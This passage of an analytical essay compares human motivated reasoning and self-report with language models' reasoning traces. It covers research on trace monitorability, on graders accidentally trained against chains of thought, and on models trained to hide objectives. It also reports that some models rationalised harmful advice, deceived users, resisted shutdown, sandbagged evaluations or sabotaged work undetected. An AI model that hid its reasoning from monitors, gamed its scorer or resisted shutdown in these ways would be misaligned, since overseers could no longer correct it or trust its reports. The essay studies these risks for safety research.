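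The theory also predicts that people will reason better when they argue with each other. In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to say which cards could disprove the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Only 9% of students working alone got the right answer, E and 7, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

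A group could succeed just because one member already knows the answer. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one solver is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 38\%$$

The groups did about twice as well as that, so discussion seems to have produced correct answers that no member would have reached alone. But only 32 students worked alone, so the 9% is a rough estimate. The puzzle also has an answer that anyone can check once they hear it, whereas Nadia's family could argue about the hospital and the bank without anyone being able to prove a point.

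Bias in making arguments is also weak evidence about why reasoning evolved. People may search for support for their own view because that support comes to mind most easily. Lombrozo reports that students learn material better when they explain it to themselves, even though they have nobody to persuade. Even if reasoning evolved for arguing, people may since have put it to other uses, such as planning.

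The experimental results are useful whether or not the evolutionary story is true. They suggest that a one-sided set of reasons doesn't show that the speaker decided beforehand, because people tend to produce one-sided reasons anyway. They also suggest that the flaws in an argument can often be seen by someone else, or by the speaker herself when she doesn't recognise the argument as her own.

### Audiences that improve thinking

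In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed what happens when people expect to have to justify their views. They found that accountability can change how people think or only what they say they think, depending on the audience and the timing.

In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, students wrote down their thoughts on issues such as affirmative action. Students who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards that person's views. Those who expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know thought in more complex ways and took more account of both sides.

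In another experiment that year, Tetlock had people read evidence about a murder case. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. This bias disappeared if he told them beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if he told them after they had read the evidence. By then they had formed an impression and could only defend it.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how people decide than about the result. Under other conditions, accountability may do nothing or make a bias worse. Even extra effort can make predictions worse, because people who must justify them may give weight to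 irrelevant facts so that nobody can accuse them of ignoring something.

Few audiences at work meet all these conditions. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies had to assess an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

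### Believing your own pitch

A speaker who wants to please an audience can lie, or she can come to believe what she is saying. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A speaker who believes her own false story doesn't show the signs of lying and avoids the mental effort of keeping the truth and the story apart.

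When they published this, most of the evidence concerned people's private biases rather than their success at fooling others. Later experiments tested the social part more directly. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) gave 688 people a difficult test and told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Even before meeting anyone, these people were privately more overconfident than the rest. Separately, partly random feedback raised some people's confidence, and the added confidence made them more persuasive.

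In 2022, Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi found a similar shift at international debating competitions. The organisers assigned debaters to sides at random, and the debaters' private beliefs moved towards the side they had to defend. So preparing a case seems able to change what a speaker believes, even when the case was clearly not her original reason for taking that side.

The main difficulty for the evolutionary claim is that people are bad at spotting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truth only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If liars rarely give themselves away, they have little need to hide the signs by believing their own lies. Von Hippel and Trivers think such experiments underestimate detection, because the participants are usually strangers with little at stake. They may be right, but the evolutionary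 claim is still less certain than the finding that a reward for persuading others can change what people privately believe.

### What plays the audience for a model?

The audience with the most lasting influence on a model is probably whatever scored its outputs in training, rather than a user who reads its answer or another model that monitors its trace. An audience can affect Nadia only if she expects one. But training changes a model's weights to favour whatever scored well, so the model may keep writing that way long after the scoring has ended, even without believing that anyone is watching.

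Suppose a purchasing agent favours supplier B because B is first on the list. What it writes may depend on what its developers rewarded.

| What training rewards | What the agent's trace might say |
|---|---|
| Matching reasoning that people wrote | A reason that buyers usually give, such as B's delivery record |
| A good final order, checked by a program | Anything that leads to a good order, including "B is first, take B" |
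| A trace that a grader likes | A reason that sounds respectable |
| A final message that a customer likes | A respectable reason in the message, and perhaps in the trace too |

A model first learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, much of it for an audience. A published proof leaves out the dead ends, and Nadia's letter to the bank leaves out the dull interviewer. The model should pick up this tidiness, but imitation gives it no particular reason to conceal aims of its own.

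Developers also train models on text from earlier models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* warns that a new model could inherit traces that are hard to monitor in this way. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

A program that checks only the final answer does not judge the reasons in the trace, so its reward does not favour public-relations speech, but it does not keep the trace readable either. Some evidence fits this expectation. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study, published in March 2026, that told models how to write their traces, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The models succeeded between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% when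 the instructions applied to the final answer. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced this control over the trace more than tenfold.

GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, identified the mistake in its trace, and then used the word four more times. Such poor control over wording is only indirect evidence of candour, because a model that can't avoid a word on command might still be able to leave out an awkward reason.

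When a grader scores the trace itself, the grader becomes an audience for it. Penalising traces that look bad can then clean up the text without changing the conduct. Lerner and Tetlock found that judging people on how they decide can improve their thinking, but the people in those experiments did not know what the audience wanted. A model in training is scored on a huge number of attempts, and its weights gradually adapt to what the grader rewards. The grader therefore ends up more like the liberal or conservative listener in Tetlock's work, whose views people knew in advance.

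Developers have sometimes accidentally let graders see reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed traces to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, which affected 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at that stage. Its staff found no measurable change in the graders' scores or in how well monitors could read the model. Redwood Research mostly accepted their conclusion that the damage was probably small. But both checks could miss a narrow change, such as the model no longer mentioning a troubling aim that it used to mention very rarely. Redwood's reviewer put the chance of a change like this at perhaps 3%.

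A reward for the trace need not be a reward for looking good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question $q$, a trace $R$ and an output $Y$, the standard definition is

$$I(R; Y \mid q) = H(Y \mid q) - H(Y \mid R, q)$$

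where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the agent orders from B and C equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A trace that always makes the order clear in advance removes all of it, and so carries one bit of information.

Earlier training had made three models' traces harder to monitor, and the method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this problem. But a trace can help a reader predict an act without revealing the motive. If the agent writes "B has the best delivery record" before every order from supplier B, a reader can predict each order and still not learn that the agent chose B because of its place on the list.

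Rewards for the visible answer can also affect the trace, because the same network writes both. If users prefer polite, respectable answers, the model may learn to write that way in its trace too. Redwood Research thinks this carry-over, along with imitation of earlier models, could plausibly do more damage than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering. If he is right, hiding the trace from graders will not be enough to keep public-relations language out of it.

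### Excuses that nobody rewarded

A model can also learn to make excuses without being rewarded for making them. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on five tasks. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one task and for recommending one kind of option in the other four, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later, or a safe choice over a risky one.

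They then gave the trained models a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and less. In their traces, they increasingly twisted the principles to fit what training had rewarded. In one trace, the model decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

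The constitution was absent during training, so the reward could not have favoured excuses for breaking it. Training gave the models a tendency to act in a certain way, and the excuses appeared when a new instruction conflicted with that tendency. This is close to Haidt's account, in which the conclusion comes first and the reasoning defends it. Models trained to prefer safe options argued against risky ones, and vice versa.

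The prompt may have exaggerated the effect. On every task except the one with harmful requests, it told the model to say which answer it thought was correct before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first answer. When Howe and Carroll instead just told the models to follow the constitution, excuses usually still increased with training, though less steadily.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning in each trace was on a scale from 1 to 5. On the task where the researchers checked its ratings, 46 of 50 were within one point of a researcher's, so they were reasonably reliable there.

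Howe and Carroll then used the original Llama model as a monitor. With more training, there were more cases in which the trace persuaded the monitor to approve an answer that it correctly flagged as breaking the constitution when it saw the answer alone. When Gemini was the monitor, this happened in at most two of about 60 cases. Trouche's participants were good at rejecting weak arguments that they thought came from someone else, but a model seems to need enough ability to do the same. Companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast.

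Howe and Carroll point out that a trace of this kind could be perfectly faithful. If the model reaches its answer by twisting a principle, a trace that shows the twisting is accurate. A reader could still believe that the model was trying to follow its principles.

### What developers say in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their traces as reassuring. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its trace only 0.3% of the time when the trace was 10,000 characters long.

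Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its trace, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being detected.

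OpenAI added that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, which may explain part of the drop in incriminating statements. A more worrying sign would be a high rate of cases in which the model misbehaves but makes no such statement.

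Training rewards may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through some layers more than once, so the model can do more steps of calculation before it has to write a token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better text prediction and some design changes help models reason without writing a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over their traces. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which training on checkable answers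 reduced control. The type of reward or the model may explain the difference, but outcome rewards may not always leave traces candid.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September saying that automated graders, the audience that could do the most to shape a model's step-by-step reasoning, should not be able to see it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Monitors still read the reasoning traces, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company tests how easy models are to monitor during training and before release.

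Redwood Research says that Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on traces when it made Claude Opus 4. It adds that Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe don't rely much on readable traces, so the accidents would damage those arguments less. But Redwood estimates that one person could have prevented most of the accidents with a couple of weeks of work.

OpenAI also wants monitoring to become part of an industry standard. Under its proposal, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would show they can monitor their models before passing a first agreed limit on capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

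Outsiders are now checking some of OpenAI's claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a four-month assessment by Apollo Research inside the company. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. To assess the incentives, Apollo will have to examine more than the graders that read reasoning traces, because rewarding pleasant answers could also shape the reasoning.

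## Do goals lie in the words or in what produces the words?

Apollo's assessment is about what training may have incentivized OpenAI's models to do. If a model has a goal of its own, it might write the goal in its trace and then follow what it wrote. Or the goal might be a tendency in the network that shapes both what the model writes and what it does, in which case the goal could be missing from the trace. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question about people.

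### Having a reason and acting on it

In a 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of a person who has a reason to turn on the television, because her favourite show is on, but turns it on because she is lonely and wants company. Both reasons make sense of what she did, but Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act.

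Davidson's opponents thought that reasons explain an act by showing that it was reasonable given the person's beliefs and desires, which they considered different from naming a cause. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but objected that the show and the loneliness both make the act reasonable, so we can't tell from reasonableness alone which one moved her. She may also have acted on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes someone who hoovers early both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

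On Davidson's account, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that this act is of that kind. Nadia wants meaningful work and believes the hospital offers it. People rarely mention both parts, since a listener can usually infer the one left out. When an agent's trace reads "B is cheapest, so order from B", the reader infers that the agent aims to save money. That may be wrong, because an agent that favours B for some other reason could write the same sentence because buyers usually accept that justification.

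Many philosophers now distinguish the considerations a person weighs from the states of mind that explain the act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, Othello decides to kill Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. His jealousy helps explain the killing, but he thinks about her supposed infidelity, not about his jealousy. A complete record of his deliberation could therefore omit his motive.

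Sandis makes a similar distinction with the example of a bakery. The smell of bread may move someone to go in and buy a loaf without being his own reason for buying it, even if he knows how the smell affects him. The position of the stockings seems to have influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in the same way.

Davidson later saw that a desire and belief can cause an act without being the person's reason for it. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, when a supplier's name influences which supplier an agent chooses just by appearing often in the trace, the words help cause the choice without giving the agent's reason for it.

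### Motives in stories and motives on questionnaires

The television example concerns a single act. In 1989, the psychologists David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that people's lasting motives include both implicit motives, which work outside awareness, and self-attributed motives, which people ascribe to themselves. Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both kinds energise and direct behaviour, so both count as motives.

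Psychologists measure implicit motives by asking people to write imaginative stories about pictures of social situations. Trained coders count certain kinds of imagery in the stories. Researchers developed the coding rules by arousing a motive in people and seeing how their stories changed. A story about an engineer determined to build a better engine would probably score for achievement. Psychologists measure self-attributed motives with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves.

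*Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) drew on 56 samples with 6,151 people who had taken both kinds of test.

| Motive | What gives the person pleasure | Correlation between the two measures | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Mastering challenging tasks | 0.139 | 0.080 to 0.198 |
| Affiliation | Close, friendly relationships | 0.116 | 0.050 to 0.182 |
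| Power | Having an impact on others | 0.038 | −0.055 to 0.131 |
| All three | | 0.130 | 0.077 to 0.183 |

A correlation of 0.13 is very low. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the chance that someone who scores above average on the questionnaire also scores above average on the stories is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.13}{\pi} \approx 54\%$$

Tossing a coin would give 50%.

The two measures also seem to predict different things. McClelland and his co-authors concluded that implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while self-attributed motives predict what they choose in a specific situation. In 1982, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis reported that stories written by new managers at AT&T helped predict how far the non-technical ones had risen 16 years later. In experiments published in 2005, Joachim Brunstein and Günter Maier found that students' stories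 predicted how much effort they put into a task, while questionnaires predicted whether they chose to continue it. So if Nadia calls herself ambitious, she may well sign up for the hardest training course, but her description is a worse guide to how hard she will work in it.

One doubt about this research is that scores from stories are noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. Let $\rho$ be the true correlation, and let $a$ and $b$ be the reliability of each measure, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is

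$$\rho \sqrt{ab}$$

Köllner and Schultheiss found an overall correlation of 0.095 before correcting for measurement noise and only 0.130 after, though they admit that the reliabilities were hard to estimate. If the true correlation were 0.5, $\sqrt{ab}$ would have to be 0.19, so two equally reliable measures would each be about four-fifths noise. Stories that noisy would be unlikely to predict anyone's career, so noise is probably not the main explanation for the low correlation.

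A more serious doubt is that writing a story and ticking boxes are very different tasks. Köllner and Schultheiss cite a review of 27 studies in which questionnaires about impulsivity correlated at just 0.097 with laboratory tests of it. In another review, of 126 studies, people's stated attitudes correlated at 0.24 with a reaction-time test of the same attitudes. Low agreement between what people say and how they perform on a task seems to be common in psychology, and we don't need two separate systems of motivation to explain it in each case.

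The correlations also varied, from −0.21 in one sample to 0.61 in another. Newer studies showed less agreement, and by about 2000 the correlation was no longer clearly different from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss had expected the opposite because the measures had improved. They had also predicted the especially low correlation for power, reasoning that people don't like to admit wanting it. But the confidence intervals for the three motives overlap, so power may not differ from the other two.

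The evidence for two systems is therefore weaker than the evidence that a person's description of her motives leaves out something that affects what she does. Even the better-supported claim matters for stated reasons, because Nadia could explain one choice correctly and still draw from it a general picture of herself that poorly predicts how she will act over the next 16 years.

### Is inner speech ever a decision?

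The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that inner speech is never itself a decision. Suppose Nadia silently says "I'll take the hospital job." For Carruthers, this is an imagined sound, much like a sentence she hears from someone else. A decision would settle what she will do without any more reasoning about whether to do it. Her sentence has an effect only after she has understood it, taken it to mean that she has decided, and acted on a wish to do what she has decided. Those later steps, which she isn't aware of, settle what she will do, though the sentence can still be an important cause of it.

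The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that a person can make up her mind by making a commitment in words that unconscious processes then carry out. In the same way, a signature concludes a contract even though it would achieve nothing without courts and clerks. Carruthers disagrees mainly because he thinks that something that needs such help to take effect isn't a decision. His standard seems too strict for everyday purposes, but it identifies the right thing to check in a model, which is whether later passes act on a token that reads "decided", since the token has no effect until they do.

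Both assume that Nadia has wants, whether or not her words express them. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater denies this in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives, and that the mind makes them up as it goes along. It uses memories of its earlier inventions as precedents, as a novelist keeps a character consistent from one chapter to the next. He often cites choice blindness as evidence. If he is right, Nadia can't misreport a deep motive for her choice, because she never had one.

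Chater's view has trouble explaining the AT&T managers. Something about them lasted 16 years and helped to predict their careers, although they had probably forgotten the stories. Chater could answer that precedents last too, and that someone who has competed before will tend to improvise competitively again. This is reasonable, but it makes his claim much less surprising, because a stock of precedents that keeps pushing new choices in one direction is a lasting disposition, which is all that "motive" has meant here. The remaining dispute is whether the disposition has a definite content, so that "What does Nadia really want?" has one true answer.

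### Three places a model's goal could be

People can take similar positions on language models. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps ordering from B, and its trace contains the sentence "The aim is to move orders to B."

The goal could be *in the text*. In that case, the agent wrote a sentence stating the aim, or found one in its instructions, and reads it on later passes. Without that sentence, nothing would direct the agent towards B. The goal could instead be *in a disposition*, a tendency that training put into the weights. The tendency would then determine which considerations the agent writes down, and the agent would favour B with or without the sentence. Or *both* could contribute, with the disposition starting the plan and the text keeping the agent on it over many steps.

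These hypotheses predict different results when researchers interfere with the trace.

| Test | Goal in the text | Goal in a disposition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the aim and keep it out | The preference for B disappears | The agent still favours B and gives other reasons | Simple orders still favour B, but long plans fall apart |
| Change "B" to "C" in the aim | The agent works for C | The agent drifts back to B | The agent works for C at first, or less consistently |
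| Hand the trace to a model without the training | The other model works for B | The other model orders from B only if the written arguments persuade it | The other model starts out working for B, then loses the thread when something unexpected happens |
| Give the trained agent a new task with an empty trace | It has no preference for B | It favours B | It favours B, though less effectively at first |

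Combining the handover with its reverse gives numbers for each contribution. Researchers take the trained agent and a copy from before the training, have each write the first half of a trace, and let each finish both halves. With invented results, the share of orders that go to B might be:

| Who finishes the trace and orders | First half by the trained agent | First half by the untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
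| Trained agent | 90% | 70% |
| Untrained copy | 60% | 30% |

If the goal were entirely in the text, the two rows would be the same. If it were entirely in the disposition, the two columns would be the same. Here, changing the weights while keeping the text raises the share by an average of

$$\frac{(90 - 60) + (70 - 30)}{2} = 35 \text{ points}$$

and changing the text while keeping the weights raises it by

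$$\frac{(90 - 70) + (60 - 30)}{2} = 25 \text{ points}$$

Together these account for the whole rise from 30% to 90%.

The 25 points measure only how much of the training's influence passed through words. They still don't show that the goal began in the text. The trained agent wrote the persuasive half, so its training is responsible for those points too. If the goal had come from the user's instructions instead, the text would be its source.

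The handover test can also mislead because a model will often continue in whatever direction a text is going. A trace can therefore give a second model an aim that the first model didn't get from the trace. If Nadia's brother read her diary and applied to the hospital, it wouldn't follow that her own ambition was in the diary. Borrowed text may also fail to influence a model for reasons unrelated to goals. In the blackmail tests by Macar and colleagues, models often overwrote sentences they hadn't written.

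### Models trained to have a goal

The most direct evidence comes from models that researchers have deliberately given a goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing the flaws, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and not to reveal what it was doing.

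The model then exploited some of the supposed flaws that this second stage had left out. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not produce that result. The behavior looks more like an aim of pleasing the scorer, applied to what the model had read about scorers.

Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

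This is consistent with the goal being part of the model's disposition. The model carried the objective into each new conversation without having to read it there. Words mattered earlier, since the model had learned about the flaws from documents, but by then the information was in its weights. Because the researchers had trained the model to keep quiet about its objective, the fourth team's failure shows only that a model's words can be made to hide a goal, not that they usually do.

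A second study from 2025, by James Chua and colleagues, is a better test of where a written aim comes from. They trained reasoning models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, with the reasoning turned off, so the training contained no written aims for the models to copy. When the researchers turned the reasoning back on, the models behaved badly in other areas too, for example by deceiving users and resisting shutdown.

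Some of the traces contained explicit plans to trick the user. Others contained reasoning that made harmful advice sound sensible, such as an argument that a dangerous dose of sleeping pills was safe. Automated monitors that read the traces often missed the second kind.

Nobody put these plans in the prompt or the training examples, so their presence in the traces is hard to explain if goals exist only in the text. The training must have changed a disposition, which then produced a confession in one trace and an excuse in another. The study doesn't show whether writing a plan also helped to produce the harmful answer. To test that, researchers would have to resample the traces until the plan stopped appearing. Removing talk of survival barely reduced blackmail in Macar and colleagues' tests, but written plans mattered a lot in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematical problems.

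The results so far suggest that a tendency to act a certain way comes mainly from the weights and the instructions, while acting on it over a long task also depends on text. But the models with planted goals are unusual. A goal that develops over months of ordinary training could be less clear-cut, and we can't tell from either study how often this happens.

Researchers could also look for goals inside the network, including ones the model could state but hasn't. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues wrote about verbalizable representations, internal states that a model can put into words. The possibility of such states complicates the choice between text and disposition, because a goal could be absent from the trace even though the model could state it if asked the right question.

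Finding an internal state that corresponds to supplier B would not settle whether B is the goal. Chalmers points out that a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a whole proposition isn't enough either, because the agent could be trying to make "Orders are moving to B" true, believing it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers would like researchers to build "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals, beliefs and other attitudes. A reasoning trace looks a little like such a record, but the system under investigation writes it.

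### What were OpenAI's agents trying to do?

In August 2026, METR published an inquiry into the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of OpenAI agents that had been involved in a security incident during an evaluation. Nobody had deliberately planted a motive in these agents. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

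As Davidson's distinction implies, an agent can write that it needs to understand the scorer, and have that as a reason, while something else causes its action. Even if the statement is accurate, it doesn't show why the agent wanted to understand the scorer. Understanding it would help both an agent that wanted a high score by any means and an agent that was unsure what the task required, so either might write "We need to find out how scoring works."

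According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that we can make sense of a particular desire only alongside the person's other desires, beliefs and intentions. So a single sentence about the scorer is weak evidence of an agent's goal. A long series of actions that make sense only if the agent was studying the scorer is much better evidence, particularly if the agent passed up chances to take the answers.

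Shkolnikov describes a comparison that could be adapted to this question. In a simulated stock-trading task, a model that made an illegal trade protects its gains by denying it, while a model that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. If the model tends to give a false report only when it benefits from doing so, the benefit probably helps to explain the lie. If it misreports its conduct equally often in both cases, it may just be inaccurate.

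Researchers could rerun the agents' evaluation in a sealed environment and give them a full description of the scorer. Agents that only wanted to understand the scorer should get on with the task, while those that wanted a high score should use the description to look for a way to cheat. Offering some of the agents the answer keys would separate the motives further.

Shkolnikov also warns against treating an objective as the model's own when the context or its training supplied it. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the script's writer devised the deception. The agents were being evaluated, so the score mattered at least partly because of their situation. This affects what we should expect from them next, though it doesn't make their conduct any safer. An agent that cares about scores only when someone is scoring it may behave differently in ordinary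 work.

The agents also exchanged messages, which makes the hypothesis about text more plausible for a group than for a single model. Agents can't read each other's internal activity, so if one formed a plan and others joined in, the plan had to reach them in writing, even if a shared disposition made them all receptive to it.

### Does readable reasoning make inner alignment easier?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that goals lie in the words, at least for what they call language agents. In these systems, a program stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to reason about them. A developer can write "Buy good paper at the lowest cost" in the agent's file instead of training a network by rewarding thousands of purchases. This reduces the risk that the agent learns the wrong aim, such as choosing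 whatever is listed first. People can also read the agent's plans and check them against the file.

This argument works if the goal is in the text. If the behavior comes from a disposition in the model's weights instead, it may serve a different aim from the one the file describes. The booking agents in *PriceBench* had sensible instructions, but some still chose the first option almost every time.

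A skeptic can go further and argue that readable goals don't solve the original problem, because the model acts on the file only through a disposition it acquired in training. Developers would still have to check what the system had learned to pursue, though the question would now be whether it pursues whatever goal is in the file rather than whether it pursues cheap paper. Checking that its written reasoning is complete might also be as hard as reading the network directly.

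Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could give a good answer to the first point. A general tendency to follow the file may be easier to test than a particular goal. Developers can write a hundred different aims, swap them in the file at random, and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match. They can't do this with an aim that exists only in the weights. The test would quickly reveal a fixed preference for the first supplier.

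Swapping files would be less good at catching a preference that matters only under pressure. An agent might follow a hundred harmless files and disregard one with an instruction to shut down. Howe and Carroll's models explained away written principles that conflicted with their training. Swapping files can therefore show that the text usually governs the agent, but developers would have to include the aims most likely to conflict with its training.

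Some people also argue that readable reasoning makes alignment harder. One problem is that a trace can make bad advice sound reasonable and reassure a reader who would have been suspicious of the advice alone, as happened with Howe and Carroll's weaker monitor. A fairly simple remedy is to have monitors judge the action both with and without the trace.

Another argument concerns training. For many tasks, developers have examples of good answers but no reliable way to grade new ones. To train on the examples directly, they would need to calculate how a small change in each weight affects the probability of the good answer. When a model reasons in words, it chooses each token at random, and the calculation can't pass back through that choice. Developers therefore tend to use a grader, which a model can learn to fool. If the model reasoned in numbers that stayed inside the network, the calculation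 could run through all its reasoning and developers wouldn't need a grader.

This is a real advantage for getting good answers, but a model can learn to reproduce good answers while pursuing a different goal. If its reasoning were a string of numbers, developers would lose their easiest way of noticing this. They can instead keep the reasoning in words and use the probability of the good answer as the reward, although this would probably take much more computing.

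On balance, readable reasoning seems to help because it gives developers words to change, and an agent's response to the change is evidence about its goal. This reason is more modest than the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give, because readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that the goal is in the words. Anyone following Lanham's proposal to oversee written reasoning would need this kind of evidence before relying on what the reasoning contains.

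### Where the comparison with people fails

Davidson's question about the television usually can't be answered for a person. We would have to know whether she would have turned it on if her show had been cancelled or a friend had been visiting, and she lived through that evening only once. Researchers can run a model through the same situation a thousand times, with and without the show. They will learn what generally influences its choice, although a random draw may have decided any particular run.

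Copying AI agents raises a question that doesn't come up for people. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same agent, and one writes "Move orders to B" in its trace while the other writes "Move orders to C". If goals lie in the text, the company has two agents with opposing goals. If goals lie in the disposition that produces the text, the two agents share one goal and give different accounts of it. Nadia can be undecided about a job, but nobody can start two copies of her from the same moment and compare what they do.

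Editing a network's internals is less of an advantage than it seems because, like the edited traces that nostalgebraist questioned, the edits may reveal little about the network's ordinary behaviour. If a surgeon made Nadia reach for a pen by stimulating part of her brain, the movement would not show that she wanted one.

People and models differ most in how they learned to give reasons. People learn acceptable reasons from those around them, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but they want things before they can talk, as a hungry baby wants milk. A language model learned from human text how people write about wanting things before developers rewarded it for doing anything. It can produce a convincing "I want to survive" because many people have written about wanting to survive, so the sentence is much weaker evidence of a want than it would be from a person.

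The picture-story test has the same problem. If a model wrote a story about an ambitious engineer, the ambition might belong to the thousands of authors it had learned from. But researchers could give a model the test before and after the kind of narrow training Chua and colleagues used, with the same pictures and many stories from each version. Both versions would have learned from the same authors, so a consistent difference between their stories would have to come from the narrow training.
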